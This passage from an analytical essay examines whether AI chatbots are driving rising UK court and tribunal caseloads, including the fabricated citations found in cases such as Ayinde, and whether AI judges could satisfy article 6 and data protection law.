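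Employment tribunals account for 24 of the entries and the First-tier Tribunal for 21. Only five come from the county court, which hears the small claims that Lord Sales had in mind. County court judges rarely publish their decisions, and people arguing about a washing machine have little reason to cite earlier cases, so the low number is almost no guide to how many people with small claims use chatbots.

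The best-known case is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which the High Court heard in 2025 together with a claim against Qatar National Bank. Lawyers for a homeless man challenging a London council's failure to house him filed papers citing five cases that did not exist. His barrister denied using AI, and the court did not establish where the citations came from. Lee, in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, credits Dame Victoria Sharp's remarks in the judgment with making the problem widely known among lawyers. According to ICLR's *The Curious Case of the Cases That Were Not*, the court also told the profession's leaders that in future it would ask whether they had ensured that everyone providing legal services understood their duties when using AI.

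A year later, in *Cork v Smith*, a judgment published on 22 May 2026, the court found fault with a large multinational law firm. Mason's *Training officers of the court in the age of AI* describes how the firm had recently invested in AI training. Most earlier cases had involved individuals using AI with little supervision. This one involved a newly qualified solicitor, which makes Lord Sales's worry about how junior lawyers learn to check their work more concrete.

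In his Sydney lecture, Sir Geoffrey Vos called the usual argument against AI based on invented citations "entirely flawed". He said a lawyer who puts false material before a court deserves punishment, whether a chatbot, a trainee or the lawyer made it up. This is a fair point about professional responsibility, but it is less helpful for litigants in person, who may not know that the citations need checking or where to look them up. The judge and the other side also still have to search for cases that don't exist.

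All this is solid evidence that false material is reaching the courts, but it can't be used to work out how many claims AI has caused. The homeless man in *Ayinde* needed somewhere to live, so his claim would almost certainly have existed without AI. ICLR also describes a former solicitor who cited some 25 non-existent cases while appealing against the decision to strike him off. He too would almost certainly have appealed without AI, because he had a strong reason to and knew how. Defendants can also file invented citations, and a defence doesn't add a new case.

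The collection also leaves out every AI-written claim that contains no detectable mistake. Charlotin warns that *AI Hallucination Cases*, which lists more than 1,400 incidents worldwide, does not cover all fake citations, let alone all use of AI in court documents. Lee's list may have grown partly because judges and opponents have learned to check citations. If chatbots stop inventing cases, as Lord Briggs expects, new entries could almost stop while the number of AI-written claims kept rising.

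## What the caseload figures show

Official caseload figures include AI-written claims even when nobody notices that a chatbot wrote them, so they avoid the main weakness of a list of detected mistakes. However, the figures don't record which claims are AI-written. They can show whether claims rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in which courts, but the cause has to be inferred.

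The Ministry of Justice counts receipts (cases arriving), disposals (cases finished) and, for tribunals, the backlog of cases still open. The table gives receipts for selected years, in thousands, along with the number of county court claims that defendants disputed and the number that went to trial. The figures come from the Ministry of Justice's *Civil courts* (2025), *Tribunals* (2024) and *Courts data*, and for the latest tribunal year from *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Tribunal years run from April to March, so "2018" in the last two columns means April 2018 to March 2019. A single employment claim is one that a worker brings alone rather than as part of a group.

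| Year | County court claims | Defended claims | Trials | Single employment claims | Benefit appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,074 | 298 | 59 | 35 | 196 |
| 2019 | 2,029 | 299 | 65 | 40 | 162 |
| 2020 | 1,296 | 250 | 45 | 42 | 93 |
| 2022 | 1,539 | 250 | 54 | 31 | 137 |
| 2024 | 1,731 | 260 | 49 | 36 | 133 |
| 2025 | 1,938 | 279 | 54 | 50 | 146 |

County court claims rose by 26% between 2022 and 2025 but were still below their level in 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. Much of the rise is a recovery from a collapse during the pandemic. Benefit appeals were also below their 2018 level. Single employment claims were well above their 2018 level, though tribunals had received 71,000 in 2009–10, after the financial crisis. The most recent quarterly figures are more striking than the annual totals.

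### A record number of county court claims

In April to June 2026, claimants lodged 571,250 claims in the county court. That was 11% more than a year earlier and the highest quarterly total since the ministry began publishing these figures in 2009, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026). On its own, this total looks like the flood of claims that Lord Briggs predicted.

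Most of the growth came from claims for less than £500, which rose by 21% to 245,000. They made up about 42,000 of the some 57,000 extra claims compared with a year before. The ministry thinks parking on private land is the likely reason. A company that runs supermarket car parks may sue thousands of drivers over unpaid charges, and it can do so without a chatbot by filling in a template with each driver's name, the date and the sum. Regan (2025), in *The insider*, cites an estimate from an anonymous submission to Parliament's Justice Committee that bulk litigation firms issue about 8,000 claims a week, which would be around 100,000 a quarter.

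Few of these claims need a judge to weigh evidence. The county court issued 368,000 judgments in the quarter, and 94% were default judgments against defendants who hadn't responded. The number of defended claims is a better guide to judges' workload, and it has grown too. It rose from 64,000 in April to June 2024 to 72,000 in the same months of 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2024, 2025), and to 82,000 in the same months of 2026 (Law Gazette, 2026). A full year at that rate would bring 328,000 defended claims, the most since 2007.

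Chatbots may have caused some of this, but more by helping defendants than by helping people sue. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026), defendants had no lawyer in 58% of defended claims in the last three months of 2025, while claimants had none in 20%. A driver who would once have ignored a parking claim can now have a chatbot write a defence in a minute. If many drivers were doing this, the share of claims that defendants dispute would probably have risen, but it was about 14% in both 2018 and April to June 2026. The growth in parking claims could be hiding a rise, since people probably ignore those claims more often than others.

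The rise in defended claims has not yet led to more trials. There were 12,000 trials in April to June 2026, 10% fewer than a year earlier. Many defended claims settle or lapse, and compulsory mediation presumably resolves some small claims that would once have reached a judge. In the last quarter of 2025, the court allocated 19,000 cases to the small claims process, 26% fewer than a year before, though the Ministry of Justice warns that these figures fluctuate and can change a lot when revised. The court held 9,600 small claims trials in that quarter, 4% more than a year before.

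The civil bulletin doesn't include the number of open cases, so waiting times are the closest available measure of the backlog. The median wait for a small claim to reach trial was 42.5 weeks in late 2024 and 36.1 weeks a year later. Legal Futures' *County court delays continue to fall, figures show* (2026) gives 37.6 weeks for January to March 2026, and by April to June the wait was back up to 41 weeks. The county court is slow, and the mean wait is still about nine weeks longer than at the end of 2019, but waits did not grow steadily as chatbots spread. An earlier report in the Law Gazette (2026) suggested that the fall in waits was partly due to a change in the mix of claims, with more simple money claims and fewer complicated cases, so the fall may slightly overstate how much the courts improved.

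### Employment claims have grown fastest relative to the past

The employment tribunal figures fit the idea of a flood of claims better. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) for April to June confirms that single claims rose 28% from the same quarter of 2025, to 14,000, and that 70,000 were open at the end of June. This backlog was 51% larger than a year earlier and the largest in the series, though the ministry estimates its count may be about 3% too high. Tribunals disposed of 6,100 single claims in the quarter, 6% fewer than a year earlier.

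The backlog could have grown because more claims arrived or because tribunals finished fewer, and the annual figures give a rough idea of how much each contributed. In 2024–25 tribunals received about 36,000 single claims and disposed of 29,000, so the backlog grew by about 7,000. In 2025–26 they received about 50,000 and disposed of 26,000, so it grew by about 24,000. The increase was 17,000 larger in the second year, with about 14,000 of that due to extra claims, whatever brought them in, and about 3,000 due to fewer disposals.

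The backlog means longer waits for workers and employers. The average claim took 59.6 weeks from receipt to disposal in April 2026, nearly three months longer than a year earlier, according to the legal expenses insurer ARAG's analysis of court service data (Legal Futures, *Employment Tribunal backlogs hit new highs as receipts rise and disposals fall*, 2026).

Tribunal figures give good reason to think that making it cheaper to claim can produce a rise of this size. Tribunals received 55,000 single claims in 2012–13. The government introduced fees in 2013, and by 2014–15 the number had fallen to 16,000. After the Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017, the total rose to 40,000 by 2019–20. A chatbot instead reduces the effort of working out what to write, but many people may find that effort just as discouraging as a fee.

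The growth also begins before anyone files a claim. Workers normally have to notify Acas, the public body that tries to settle workplace disputes, before they can go to a tribunal. Acas' *Statistical bulletin* reports that its monthly total of individual cases rose by 40% between July 2023 and September 2025. A notification requires little more than names and addresses, so a tool that only improved people's documents wouldn't explain much of that rise. Chatbots telling people they had a case might explain more of it, as might an increase in the number of people who fell out with their employers.

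Judge Barry Clarke, who leads the employment tribunals in England and Wales, said in March that the increase had no obvious explanation. He said judges' view that AI may be making claims more complex was anecdotal, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026).

### Benefit appeals rose late and suddenly

People lodged 46,000 appeals against decisions about their benefits in April to June 2026, 55% more than in the same months of 2025. The tribunal disposed of 31,000. At the end of June, 129,000 appeals were open, 63% more than a year earlier, although the Ministry of Justice is investigating a possible overcount of about 5,000. The average appeal took 37 weeks, three weeks longer than a year before.

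The release of ChatGPT does not by itself explain when appeals rose. They stayed roughly level from the spring of 2022 until the autumn of 2025, almost three years after the release, and then jumped. Chatbots have improved since 2022 and many more people use them, so a delayed effect is possible. But appeals about disability living allowance nearly tripled, while those about universal credit rose by 48% and those about personal independence payment, the main disability benefit for working-age adults, rose by 52%. A chatbot should be about as useful for one of these benefits as for another, so the difference suggests that another factor is involved, such as a change in how many people the Department for Work and Pensions refuses.

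Government decisions can strongly affect a tribunal's caseload. Immigration appeals, for example, rose by 49% in 2025–26, to 118,000, after several years of growth that the Ministry of Justice attributes to the Home Office working through old asylum claims. In April to June 2026 they were 21% lower than a year earlier, although chatbots were at least as available.

If AI were bringing in weak benefit appeals, people would probably win less often. They won 60% of the appeals that reached a hearing in April to June 2026, the same share as a year before. But the average appeal decided in those months had started about 37 weeks earlier, before most of the jump, so the success rate in early 2027 will be a better test.

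### Two analyses of whether AI is responsible

Two posts on the UK Constitutional Law Association's blog examine the claim that AI is increasing caseloads. In *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* (March 2026), Tomlinson and Meers set out what it would take to prove it. They collected no data of their own but relied on Sir Geoffrey Vos's forecast and the Australian Fair Work Commission's figures. They concluded that it was not clear "if, where, or to what extent" AI was responsible.

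Tomlinson and Meers also distinguished three ways in which AI might have this effect. It might tell people that a court or tribunal exists for their kind of problem, help them see that a grievance is a legal matter, or save them the work of writing. The first two should increase the number of notifications to Acas and of simple forms submitted. The third should matter most where the paperwork is heaviest. They added that a surge would partly reflect badly on the old system, since it would mean that many people had been unable to use it.

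In an October post, Guy and Tomlinson turned to judicial review, in which someone asks the High Court to decide whether a public body has acted lawfully. The ministry's quarterly counts show 2,630 applications in the first half of 2026. If the second half matches the first, the year's total will be 5,260, against 3,647 in 2025 and 2,953 in 2024. Guy and Tomlinson give the increases over those two years as 36% and 56%, but their totals imply 44% and 78%. They appear to have divided each difference by the average of the two years' totals instead of by the earlier year's total.

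Applications rose most outside immigration and crime, in areas such as planning, housing and social security. There were 1,670 such applications in six months, compared with 2,204 in the whole of 2025. Guy and Tomlinson point out that these applications often passed 2,000 a year in the 1990s and 2000s, so the level is less unusual than the speed of the rise.

Guy and Tomlinson treat AI use as a possible explanation worth testing. The judge in charge of the Administrative Court, which hears these cases, had told a meeting in June that he suspected litigants in person were using it. Guy and Tomlinson would be surprised by a large effect in judicial review, because a claim is harder and more expensive to start than a complaint to a public body. They propose looking at the permission stage, when a judge decides whether a claim is arguable enough to go further. If chatbots were producing hopeless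 claims, judges should be refusing permission in a larger proportion of cases.

In 2025 about 1,400 applications reached the permission stage. Judges gave permission, at least in part, in 320 of them and found 190 to be totally without merit. Comparing those proportions with earlier years could help detect bad AI-written claims, but not good ones. A chatbot that helped a homeless family bring a good case would add to the caseload without raising the refusal rate. In Solicitors Journal's *Judicial review claims rise significantly* (2026), the Law Society's president explains the latest increase differently, pointing to education, housing and homelessness cases. These would rise if councils were failing more people or if more people could challenge them.

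Ombudsmen investigate complaints about public bodies at no charge to the complainant, so chatbots should affect their caseloads more than they affect judicial review. Guy and Tomlinson report that ombudsmen's caseloads are rising too, and they quote an ombudsman's briefing on how sudden growth leads to backlogs, longer waits and a loss of public confidence. They cite the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an economic research institute, on the tribunals' record backlogs. Many public servants blame chatbots for more and longer complaints, according to TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'*. Their accounts add to the testimony, but rising backlogs alone don't show what caused them.

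### American courts provide the best comparison

The strongest evidence that chatbots bring in more litigants comes from US federal courts, which have recorded for many years whether each party had a lawyer. If people use chatbots in place of lawyers, claims filed without a lawyer should increase more than other claims.

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) analysed about 2.8 million civil filings from 2008 to 2025. The share of plaintiffs who represented themselves rose from 11.33% before generative AI became widely available to 16.94% afterwards. The increase remained when he allowed for existing trends and other differences between the cases.

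He then looked for signs of AI in the complaints themselves, mainly in civil rights and certain other statutory cases, where the increase was especially large. His detector measures features of writing style, and he set its threshold using complaints from before chatbots so that people who naturally write in a stiff, regular way would not inflate the result. The detector flagged a net 13.9% of the later complaints that were not on standard forms.

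These two findings don't fully match. If 11.33% is the normal rate, about a third of the self-represented plaintiffs in the later period are extra, but the share of complaints with detectable AI writing is less than half of that. Some plaintiffs may have edited the chatbot's text, or taken its advice and written the complaint themselves, and the detector would probably miss both. Part of the increase may also be unrelated to AI.

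A second study, *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), covered 89 federal districts and excluded prisoners' cases from its main comparison. The share of cases with a self-represented party stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022, then rose sharply. By 2025 the number of these cases had grown by 86%, from 22,234 to 41,377, while cases in which everyone had a lawyer grew by 21%. It also found that self-representation increased most in the kinds of suit that require the most drafting, which is what one would expect if chatbots were the cause and is hard to explain by a weak economy. The largest increase was in bankruptcy and antitrust actions, but there are fewer than 3,000 of these a year, so that result deserves less weight than the general pattern.

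The stability before 2022 makes this much better evidence than a rising total, and makes it possible to estimate the size of the effect. If self-represented cases had grown by 21%, like the others, there would have been about 27,000 of them in 2025. The 14,400 cases above that number make up roughly 6% of all the cases in the comparison. Even if AI caused all of them, the increase would be noticeable but would not have overwhelmed the courts. Some of those litigants might also have hired a lawyer if they had not had a chatbot, in which case their cases are not additional.

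US federal courts are very different from the British courts that hear small claims. They hear relatively few everyday disputes, and Americans can sue there over many things that would go to a tribunal in England. But the study's design would be easy to copy.

### How to tell AI from the other explanations

Employment tribunals ought to have the data for a British version of the American comparison, but the Ministry of Justice has suspended its annual figures on who had a lawyer there while it combines two computer systems. If workers without lawyers accounted for nearly all of the increase in claims, there would be good reason to suspect AI, but employers or the law would be a more sensible place to look if claims by workers with lawyers had risen just as fast.

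New rights can also bring in new claims. The Employment Rights Act 2025 is one possible cause of the rise in the tribunals, but in 2026 lawyers still expected its effect to come later. Harris (2026), in *Employment Tribunal Backlog Continues to Grow*, calls a further surge "widely anticipated". The Act therefore probably explains little of the rise up to March. From now on, new rights and better chatbots will both increase claims, so their effects will be harder to separate. The same problem will soon affect housing, where new rights for tenants in England took effect on 1 May 2026. Breaking claims down by subject would help, because a new right should increase claims about that right, while chatbots should increase claims of many kinds.

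A rise in claims can have causes other than AI. Damages claims other than those for personal injury rose by 68% in 2025. The Ministry of Justice attributes recent growth in this category to a procedural change that applies to minor road accidents after May 2021. People have three years to sue, so in June 2024 they began lodging claims to meet the deadline.

The economy may also affect the number of claims. When firms dismiss more people, more people claim unfair dismissal, which is one reason the 2009–10 figure was so high. Comparing claims with the number of redundancies and dismissals would show whether dismissed workers had become more likely to sue. Publishing separate county court figures for the largest claimants would show how much of the growth came from claimants other than the parking companies.

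None of these comparisons would show who had used AI. The obvious model for finding out is the Fair Work Commission's new disclosure rule. It depends on people being honest, and a tribunal would still have to ask whether they would have claimed without AI, but adding a question to the claim form would take little effort. Once the cases had finished, comparing success rates could then show whether people who used AI brought weaker cases than those who didn't.

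### Longer claims use up judges' time as well

Judges can run out of time even if the number of claims stays the same. If a chatbot expands a dismissed worker's two-page complaint to thirty pages by adding allegations of discrimination and whistleblowing, it still counts as one claim in the statistics.

The tribunal figures contain a few hints of this. In the first quarter of 2026, the 12,000 single claims on the newer of the two computer systems contained 26,000 legal complaints, or about 2.2 each. Disability discrimination made up 16% of all complaints, up three percentage points in a year, and those cases tend to be harder than a claim for unpaid wages. At Acas, the share of cases in the "open track", its category for the more complex disputes, rose in every quarter that its bulletin covers. The larger share of discrimination complaints may mean that more people are suffering discrimination,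 or that chatbots are advising people to allege it. Several years of figures for complaints per claim would help to test whether AI leads people to include every possible complaint, but the ministry says its figures aren't yet comparable from year to year.

Australia's Federal Court told the government that a case with a litigant in person may need two or three times as many hearings, orders and communications as one in which every party has a lawyer (So, 2026, *Federal Court fields major uptick in self-litigated cases*). Litigants in person were involved in about 19% of the proceedings before its judges. If those cases took two or three times the normal effort, they would take up between a third and two fifths of the work. However, such cases were demanding long before chatbots, and over half of the cases that litigants in person filed concerned migration, where people often have strong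 reasons to go to court.

Longer claims could also explain why employment tribunals finished fewer cases last year while receiving more, but so could a shortage of judges. The Work Rights Centre, a charity, blames judicial capacity, administrative delays and reduced access to legal advice, as well as unfocused claims. The number of days judges sat would help to settle this. If they sat as often as before, cases were probably taking longer, but if they sat less often, the length of the claims may not matter much. The Ministry of Justice has postponed publishing those figures too, and it does not publish the length of the documents people file, which would be the most direct measure.

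### Growth and the cases Lord Sales named

Lord Sales's suggestions fit only part of this growth. The increase in low-value civil disputes is largely in parking claims, and when a driver doesn't respond, there is no dispute for an AI to decide. He presumably had defended cases in mind, in which two people disagree about a debt or a faulty purchase. The number of defended cases has grown by 28% in two years, but the number of trials hasn't grown.

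Welfare is a closer match, since benefit appeals have risen faster than anything else in the recent figures. An AI that replaced the officials who first consider claims could reduce appeals if it got more decisions right. There is plenty of room for improvement, because people win 60% of the appeals that reach a hearing.

Lord Sales's reported list does not include employment claims, although the British figures make an effect of AI most plausible there. Many of these claims depend on why a manager dismissed someone or whether a witness is telling the truth, so they would be poor candidates for a first experiment. The list does include planning decisions, but the ministry's main judicial review figures combine planning with housing, education and much else. Under his model, a human court would review an AI's decisions. People would probably challenge its planning decisions in the Administrative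 Court, which already receives the judicial review cases and whose caseload is rising quickly.

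## Whether the law would allow AI to decide these cases

Lord Sales's model for planning and welfare decisions would give the Administrative Court more work, because review by a human court might be what makes an AI's decision compatible with article 6. The article entitles anyone whose civil rights or obligations are in dispute to "a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time" before "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". Under the Human Rights Act 1998, British courts and other public bodies act unlawfully if they breach the article, unless an Act of Parliament leaves them no choice.

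Article 6 covers the £800 claim over the washing machine, and the European Court of Human Rights has also applied it to planning and welfare decisions. It doesn't explicitly require a human judge, but the people who wrote it in 1950 were almost certainly thinking only of human judges.

### What a tribunal has to be

The Strasbourg definition of a tribunal is broad in some respects. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the Convention* (2024), a tribunal decides disputes by applying rules of law and following a set procedure, and its decisions are binding. It need not be an ordinary court, and the judges have accepted a Greek committee on forestry disputes and the Court of Arbitration for Sport. An AI system that applied consumer law to the washing machine dispute and ordered the shop to pay would be doing a tribunal's work, provided no official could change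 the order afterwards.

The definition is stricter about who sits on the tribunal. In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v Iceland* (2020), a case about irregular judicial appointments, the court held that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen on merit, for their technical competence and moral integrity. Researchers can measure whether software is competent, but it is hard to see what moral integrity would mean for it. The court was trying to stop politicians from interfering with appointments and had no reason to think about machines, so a later court might ask only whether the system was reliable. As the law stands, though, the ruling is a serious obstacle to AI judges.

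Independence depends largely on who controls the system. The Ministry of Justice or the courts service would presumably buy and run it. In *Bryan v United Kingdom* (1995), the Strasbourg court held that a planning inspector was not independent because a minister could take the case away from him at any time, whether or not the minister had ever considered doing so. A ministry that could retrain an AI system or switch it off halfway through a case would have similar power over it. Lord Briggs is also uneasy about the suppliers. He points out that judges swear an oath, while most AI platforms belong to a few large, mainly American corporations that owe the UK no loyalty. Putting judges in charge of the system and fixing its version for the length of a case would address some of these concerns.

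To assess impartiality, the court asks whether a judge is actually biased and whether an observer would have good reason to fear bias. Software has no personal ties to the parties, but it may have learned to favour one kind of party, and outsiders may not be able to tell. Vos (2025), in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, raised this worry about training and then argued that a machine can't be independent, because its programming and learning always dictate its response. He admitted that upbringing and education shape human judges too, but he thought the crucial difference was that machines cannot feel empathy or show mercy.

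That is a reason to want human judges, but a weak reason to call a machine partial. A judge who applies a 24-hour notice clause to six piano lessons doesn't need to show mercy to anyone. The objections about training and control seem stronger. Sir Geoffrey concluded only that an AI was "probably" not an independent and impartial tribunal, and said he could see both sides.

He also feared that, if he was right, a judge might breach article 6 whenever machine learning informed a decision. This seems to go too far, since a judge who reads an AI summary and then makes up her own mind is still the tribunal. But the problem would be real if a judge only approved an AI's draft.

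The words "established by law" cause a simpler problem. In *Ezgeta v Croatia* (2017), the court found a breach because a court administrator had conducted proceedings without authority under Croatian law. If a county court used an AI judge without legal authority, the AI's rulings would have the same defect, however good they were. But the court accepted a body that Albania had set up for a transitional period to reassess its judges and prosecutors, so article 6 doesn't rule out a pilot merely because it would be short.

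### Giving up the right to a human court

People often waive their right to a court. When two companies put an arbitration clause in a contract, they agree to take their disputes to a private arbitrator, and the Strasbourg court does not object to this in principle. Lord Sales was presumably thinking of such cases when he said, according to Hilborne's report, that waiver already had a "recognised place" in the case law.

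In *Schmidt v Latvia* (2017), the court held that nobody can waive a right without knowing about it. The waiver must also be free and unequivocal, with safeguards that match the importance of the right. In *Tabbane v Switzerland* (2016), a businessman had agreed to arbitration in Switzerland and given up the right to challenge the result in the Swiss courts. His complaint failed because he had made that choice freely.

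The speed skater Claudia Pechstein had also accepted arbitration, but she would have risked exclusion from international competition if she had refused. In *Mutu and Pechstein v Switzerland* (2018), the court treated her arbitration as compulsory, so it had to meet the standards of article 6. The footballer Adrian Mutu did have a choice, but he had not unequivocally agreed to arbitrators who lacked independence, since he had tried to have one of them removed.

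In an older case, *Deweer v Belgium* (1980), a Belgian butcher was accused of overcharging for pork. The prosecutor let him choose between paying 10,000 francs and having his shop closed while he waited for a trial. He paid, giving up his chance to defend himself in court. The Strasbourg judges held that he had acted under constraint, so his waiver did not count.

Suppose the customer with the broken washing machine has no lawyer, and the county court offers her an AI ruling tomorrow or a hearing before a judge in a year. The delay differs from the threat to the butcher's shop because nobody created it to make her agree. But the state runs the court and is responsible for the queue. If waiting would only mean some trips to the launderette, judges would probably accept that she chose freely. The woman whose universal credit almost disappeared, however, may owe rent this month. She can't really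 wait a year, and a court should be much more reluctant to find that her consent was voluntary.

The customer would also have to understand the offer, including at least that no human would decide her case, how often the system makes mistakes in cases like hers, and whether she could appeal. A litigant in person may have nobody to ask except a chatbot. After Mutu's case, a box marked "I agree to a fast online decision" would probably not be enough, because a customer could tick it without realising she was giving up an independent human judge.

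The shop would also have to agree, and if it expects to lose, it has good reason to prefer a year's delay. A defendant who ignores the claim has not agreed. In a planning case, a homeowner who wants a loft room can't waive the rights of the neighbour whose garden it would overlook. Waiver therefore works best when both parties want a quick answer, and they may be the people who were most likely to settle anyway.

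People who are free to choose an AI ruling at first may later come under pressure to accept one. If the courts penalised people who refused, as they can penalise those who skip compulsory mediation, or charged them much more for a human hearing, their choice would start to look like Pechstein's. If Parliament sent every claim below £1,000 to an AI, there would be no waiver, and the system would have to satisfy article 6 itself or be subject to adequate review.

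Companies could not easily use small print to get round this. Under the Arbitration Act 1996, a clause that commits a consumer to arbitrate a claim of £5,000 or less is unfair and doesn't bind them. At least if the AI's decision counted as arbitration, this rule would presumably protect the phone customer who had to tick a box, but not the florists, who are in business.

Sir Geoffrey sees little difficulty in letting businesses use AI arbitrators. Vos (2026), in *AI in Arbitration*, argues that parties who can choose their arbitrator and the governing law should be able to choose a machine too. They could still ask a court to set aside an award for serious irregularity. He is stricter about the courts, because a judge's decision is a person's last chance to assert her rights. Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, argues that people should go without a human decision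 in court only if they give fully informed consent and Parliament has changed the law. He repeated the point about consent in Sydney in August, according to Sinha (2026) in *UK judge says AI will decide cases but warns Australia*.

### How a human court can cure a defective decision

Lord Sales's other route doesn't need anyone's consent. A body that falls short of article 6 can make the first decision if a court with "full jurisdiction" can then correct it. In principle, that court must be able to examine every relevant question of fact and law, but in practice the European Court of Human Rights accepts a more limited review in specialised fields. It says how limited the review can be depends on the subject of the decision, the procedure the first decision-maker followed, and what the parties disagree about.

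*Bryan* is the leading example. A council had ordered Mr Bryan to demolish two brick buildings on his land, and a planning inspector rejected most of his appeal. The High Court could not reconsider the merits, but it could intervene if the inspector had misunderstood the law or drawn a perverse or irrational conclusion from the facts. Although the inspector was not independent, the Strasbourg court found no breach. He had held a proper inquiry, nobody was still disputing the basic facts, and the High Court had dealt with each of Mr Bryan's arguments. The remaining issue was a judgment about planning policy, which courts across Europe usually leave to specialists.

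The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, extended this reasoning to welfare in *Runa Begum v Tower Hamlets* (2003). Runa Begum, who was homeless, turned down a flat the council had offered her, partly because she thought the area had problems with drugs and racism. A council manager reviewed the case and found that the flat was suitable and that she should have taken it. She could appeal to the county court only on a point of law, which the Lords thought was enough. The manager was not independent and had to settle some disputed facts, but those facts were part of a broader judgment about housing that Parliament could reasonably leave to officials.

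*Tsfayo v United Kingdom* (2006) had the opposite result. Ms Tsfayo had applied late for housing benefit and needed a good reason for the delay. She said she had not received the council's letters. A board of councillors from the same council, which would have had to pay part of the money, didn't believe her. The High Court had no power to decide for itself whether she was telling the truth. The Strasbourg court found a breach because this was a simple question of fact that required no expertise, and no independent body had decided it.

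An AI's planning judgments therefore fit Lord Sales's model better than its findings about a person's honesty do. If an AI refuses permission for the room in the roof because the window would overlook the garden next door, a judge can read the drawings, the policy and the reasons, and see whether the AI misread the policy or ignored the homeowner's offer to use frosted glass. She can do this without deciding how much overlooking is too much. In the dispute over £900, nearly everything depends on whether the friend is lying about a birthday present. If the judge could only check the AI's reasons for legal errors, its view of his honesty would stand, and he would be in Ms Tsfayo's position. To correct that, the judge would have to hear both friends herself.

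The distinction is not absolute. *Fazia Ali v United Kingdom* (2015) raised much the same sort of question, because a homeless woman denied receiving a letter from the council, but the court found no breach. Officials had already investigated the facts thoroughly, under a scheme meant to deal with many small cases economically and fairly. Lord Sales could cite this to support AI decisions on welfare, where there are also a very large number of cases.

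His analogy is weaker in other ways. Judges defer to a planning inspector partly because of the inspector's professional experience, and they would need measurements of an AI's accuracy before giving it the same deference. Mr Bryan also had an inquiry. An AI that only read the papers would offer less procedural protection, so a court would have to examine its decision more closely.

The court would also need to know why the AI had decided as it did. Vos (2025) mentioned experiments in which machines gave equally compelling reasons for opposite results, which suggests that a well-written explanation may reveal little about how the system reached its answer. In his November 2025 lecture to government lawyers, Sales said that judicial review is badly set up for finding this out. It rarely involves witnesses or orders to disclose documents, and claimants normally have three months at most to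 start. He suggested that courts might have to hear and cross-examine experts, extend time limits and make the public body explain its system. Those changes would make review a better safeguard, but also slower and more expensive.

Even a successful challenge might not help much if the case went back to the same software. In *Kingsley v United Kingdom* (2002), about a casino executive whom the regulator had found unfit for his position, the Strasbourg court held that a reviewing court must be able to decide the case afresh or send it to a body that can. An AI that had misread a rule would probably misread it again, so somebody would have to correct the system or give the case to a human.

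Article 6 requires more of the reviewing court when a regulator punishes someone. In a French case about a doctor, the court did not meet that requirement because it could not consider whether the penalty was proportionate to the misconduct. If an AI took away a food stall's licence as a punishment for poor hygiene, a judge would probably need the power to decide that a warning was enough.

*Bryan* applies even less readily to low-value civil disputes, because the idea that review can cure a defect developed in cases about officials and professional bodies. In *De Cubber v Belgium* (1984), a criminal court included a judge who had earlier investigated the same case. The Strasbourg court refused to relax the requirements for ordinary trial courts merely because the defendant could appeal. It accepts that a higher court can sometimes repair an earlier breach, but a county court that used AI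 to make first-instance decisions would have trouble relying on cases about planning inspectors. It would be much safer to give any losing party a fresh hearing before a judge.

### Data protection after the 2025 Act

Data protection law is another obstacle, besides article 6. In his April 2026 lecture, Vos pointed to article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by automated means. The UK had its own copy of that rule until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with a looser one. While the bill was before Parliament, Summers (2025) warned in *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform* that it would "quietly water down" the existing limits.

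The old rule banned such decisions unless the person had explicitly consented, a contract made them necessary, or a law authorised them. The new rule generally lets an organisation make them if it tells the person about the decision, lets her comment on it and contest it, and allows her to obtain human intervention. The rule applies when there was no meaningful human involvement and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. An order to pay £80 would be covered because it has a legal effect.

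The limits are tighter when a decision relies on sensitive information, such as details of a person's health. The organisation needs either that person's explicit consent or a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest. An AI could perhaps decide the universal credit case about early wages under the looser rule, since it concerns dates and payments. But an appeal over a disability benefit would almost always involve medical evidence, so the tighter limits would apply. A dispute between two companies may involve very little personal data, in which case these rules would hardly matter.

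The right to human intervention fits badly with a final AI decision, even one both parties had agreed to, but much better with Lord Sales's model of human review. It is less certain how far the safeguards would bind a court, because data protection law exempts courts from several of its rules when they act judicially, and the regulator can't supervise their judicial work.

A court might try to avoid the rules by having a judge approve each AI decision. If she approved a hundred in an afternoon, her involvement would not be very meaningful. But the Act lets ministers define meaningful involvement by regulation. This power would be awkward for judicial independence if it let a minister decide how closely a judge had to look at a case.

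### Whether Parliament would have to legislate

A looser data protection rule doesn't give anyone the power to use an AI judge. In his 2025 lecture, Sales said the first question for any public body that wants to automate its decisions is whether it has the legal power to do so. When Parliament gives a power to a minister or official, it doesn't follow that a machine may exercise it. Many of the relevant Acts date from before anyone in Parliament had considered this possibility.

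He saw a particular difficulty with discretion. An official with discretion must consider each case individually and be willing to depart from a general policy, so it may be unlawful to hand the decision to a system that the official doesn't oversee. He also thought AI was, for the moment, poorly suited to evaluative judgments, such as whether someone is of good character. He singled out welfare and social housing as areas where it may be particularly important to keep humans in the process as "safety-valves".

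A year later he named planning and welfare as possible fields for AI decisions. The two speeches can be reconciled, since the earlier one was mainly about existing law and the later one about experiments that Parliament could authorise. A reviewing judge could also act as the safety valve, though only for people who managed to bring a case. But the speeches are still in tension, because planning suits article 6 review on the ground that so much of it is a matter of judgment, which he had said AI was not yet good at.

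Little other law fills the gap. The law firm HSF Kramer (2025) noted that no specific legal framework governs automated decisions by the state. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms to Parliament, has chosen the subject as one of ten new projects, according to Local Government Lawyer. Roe (2026), in *Justice by AI?*, called the rules on AI in the courts "strikingly underdeveloped".

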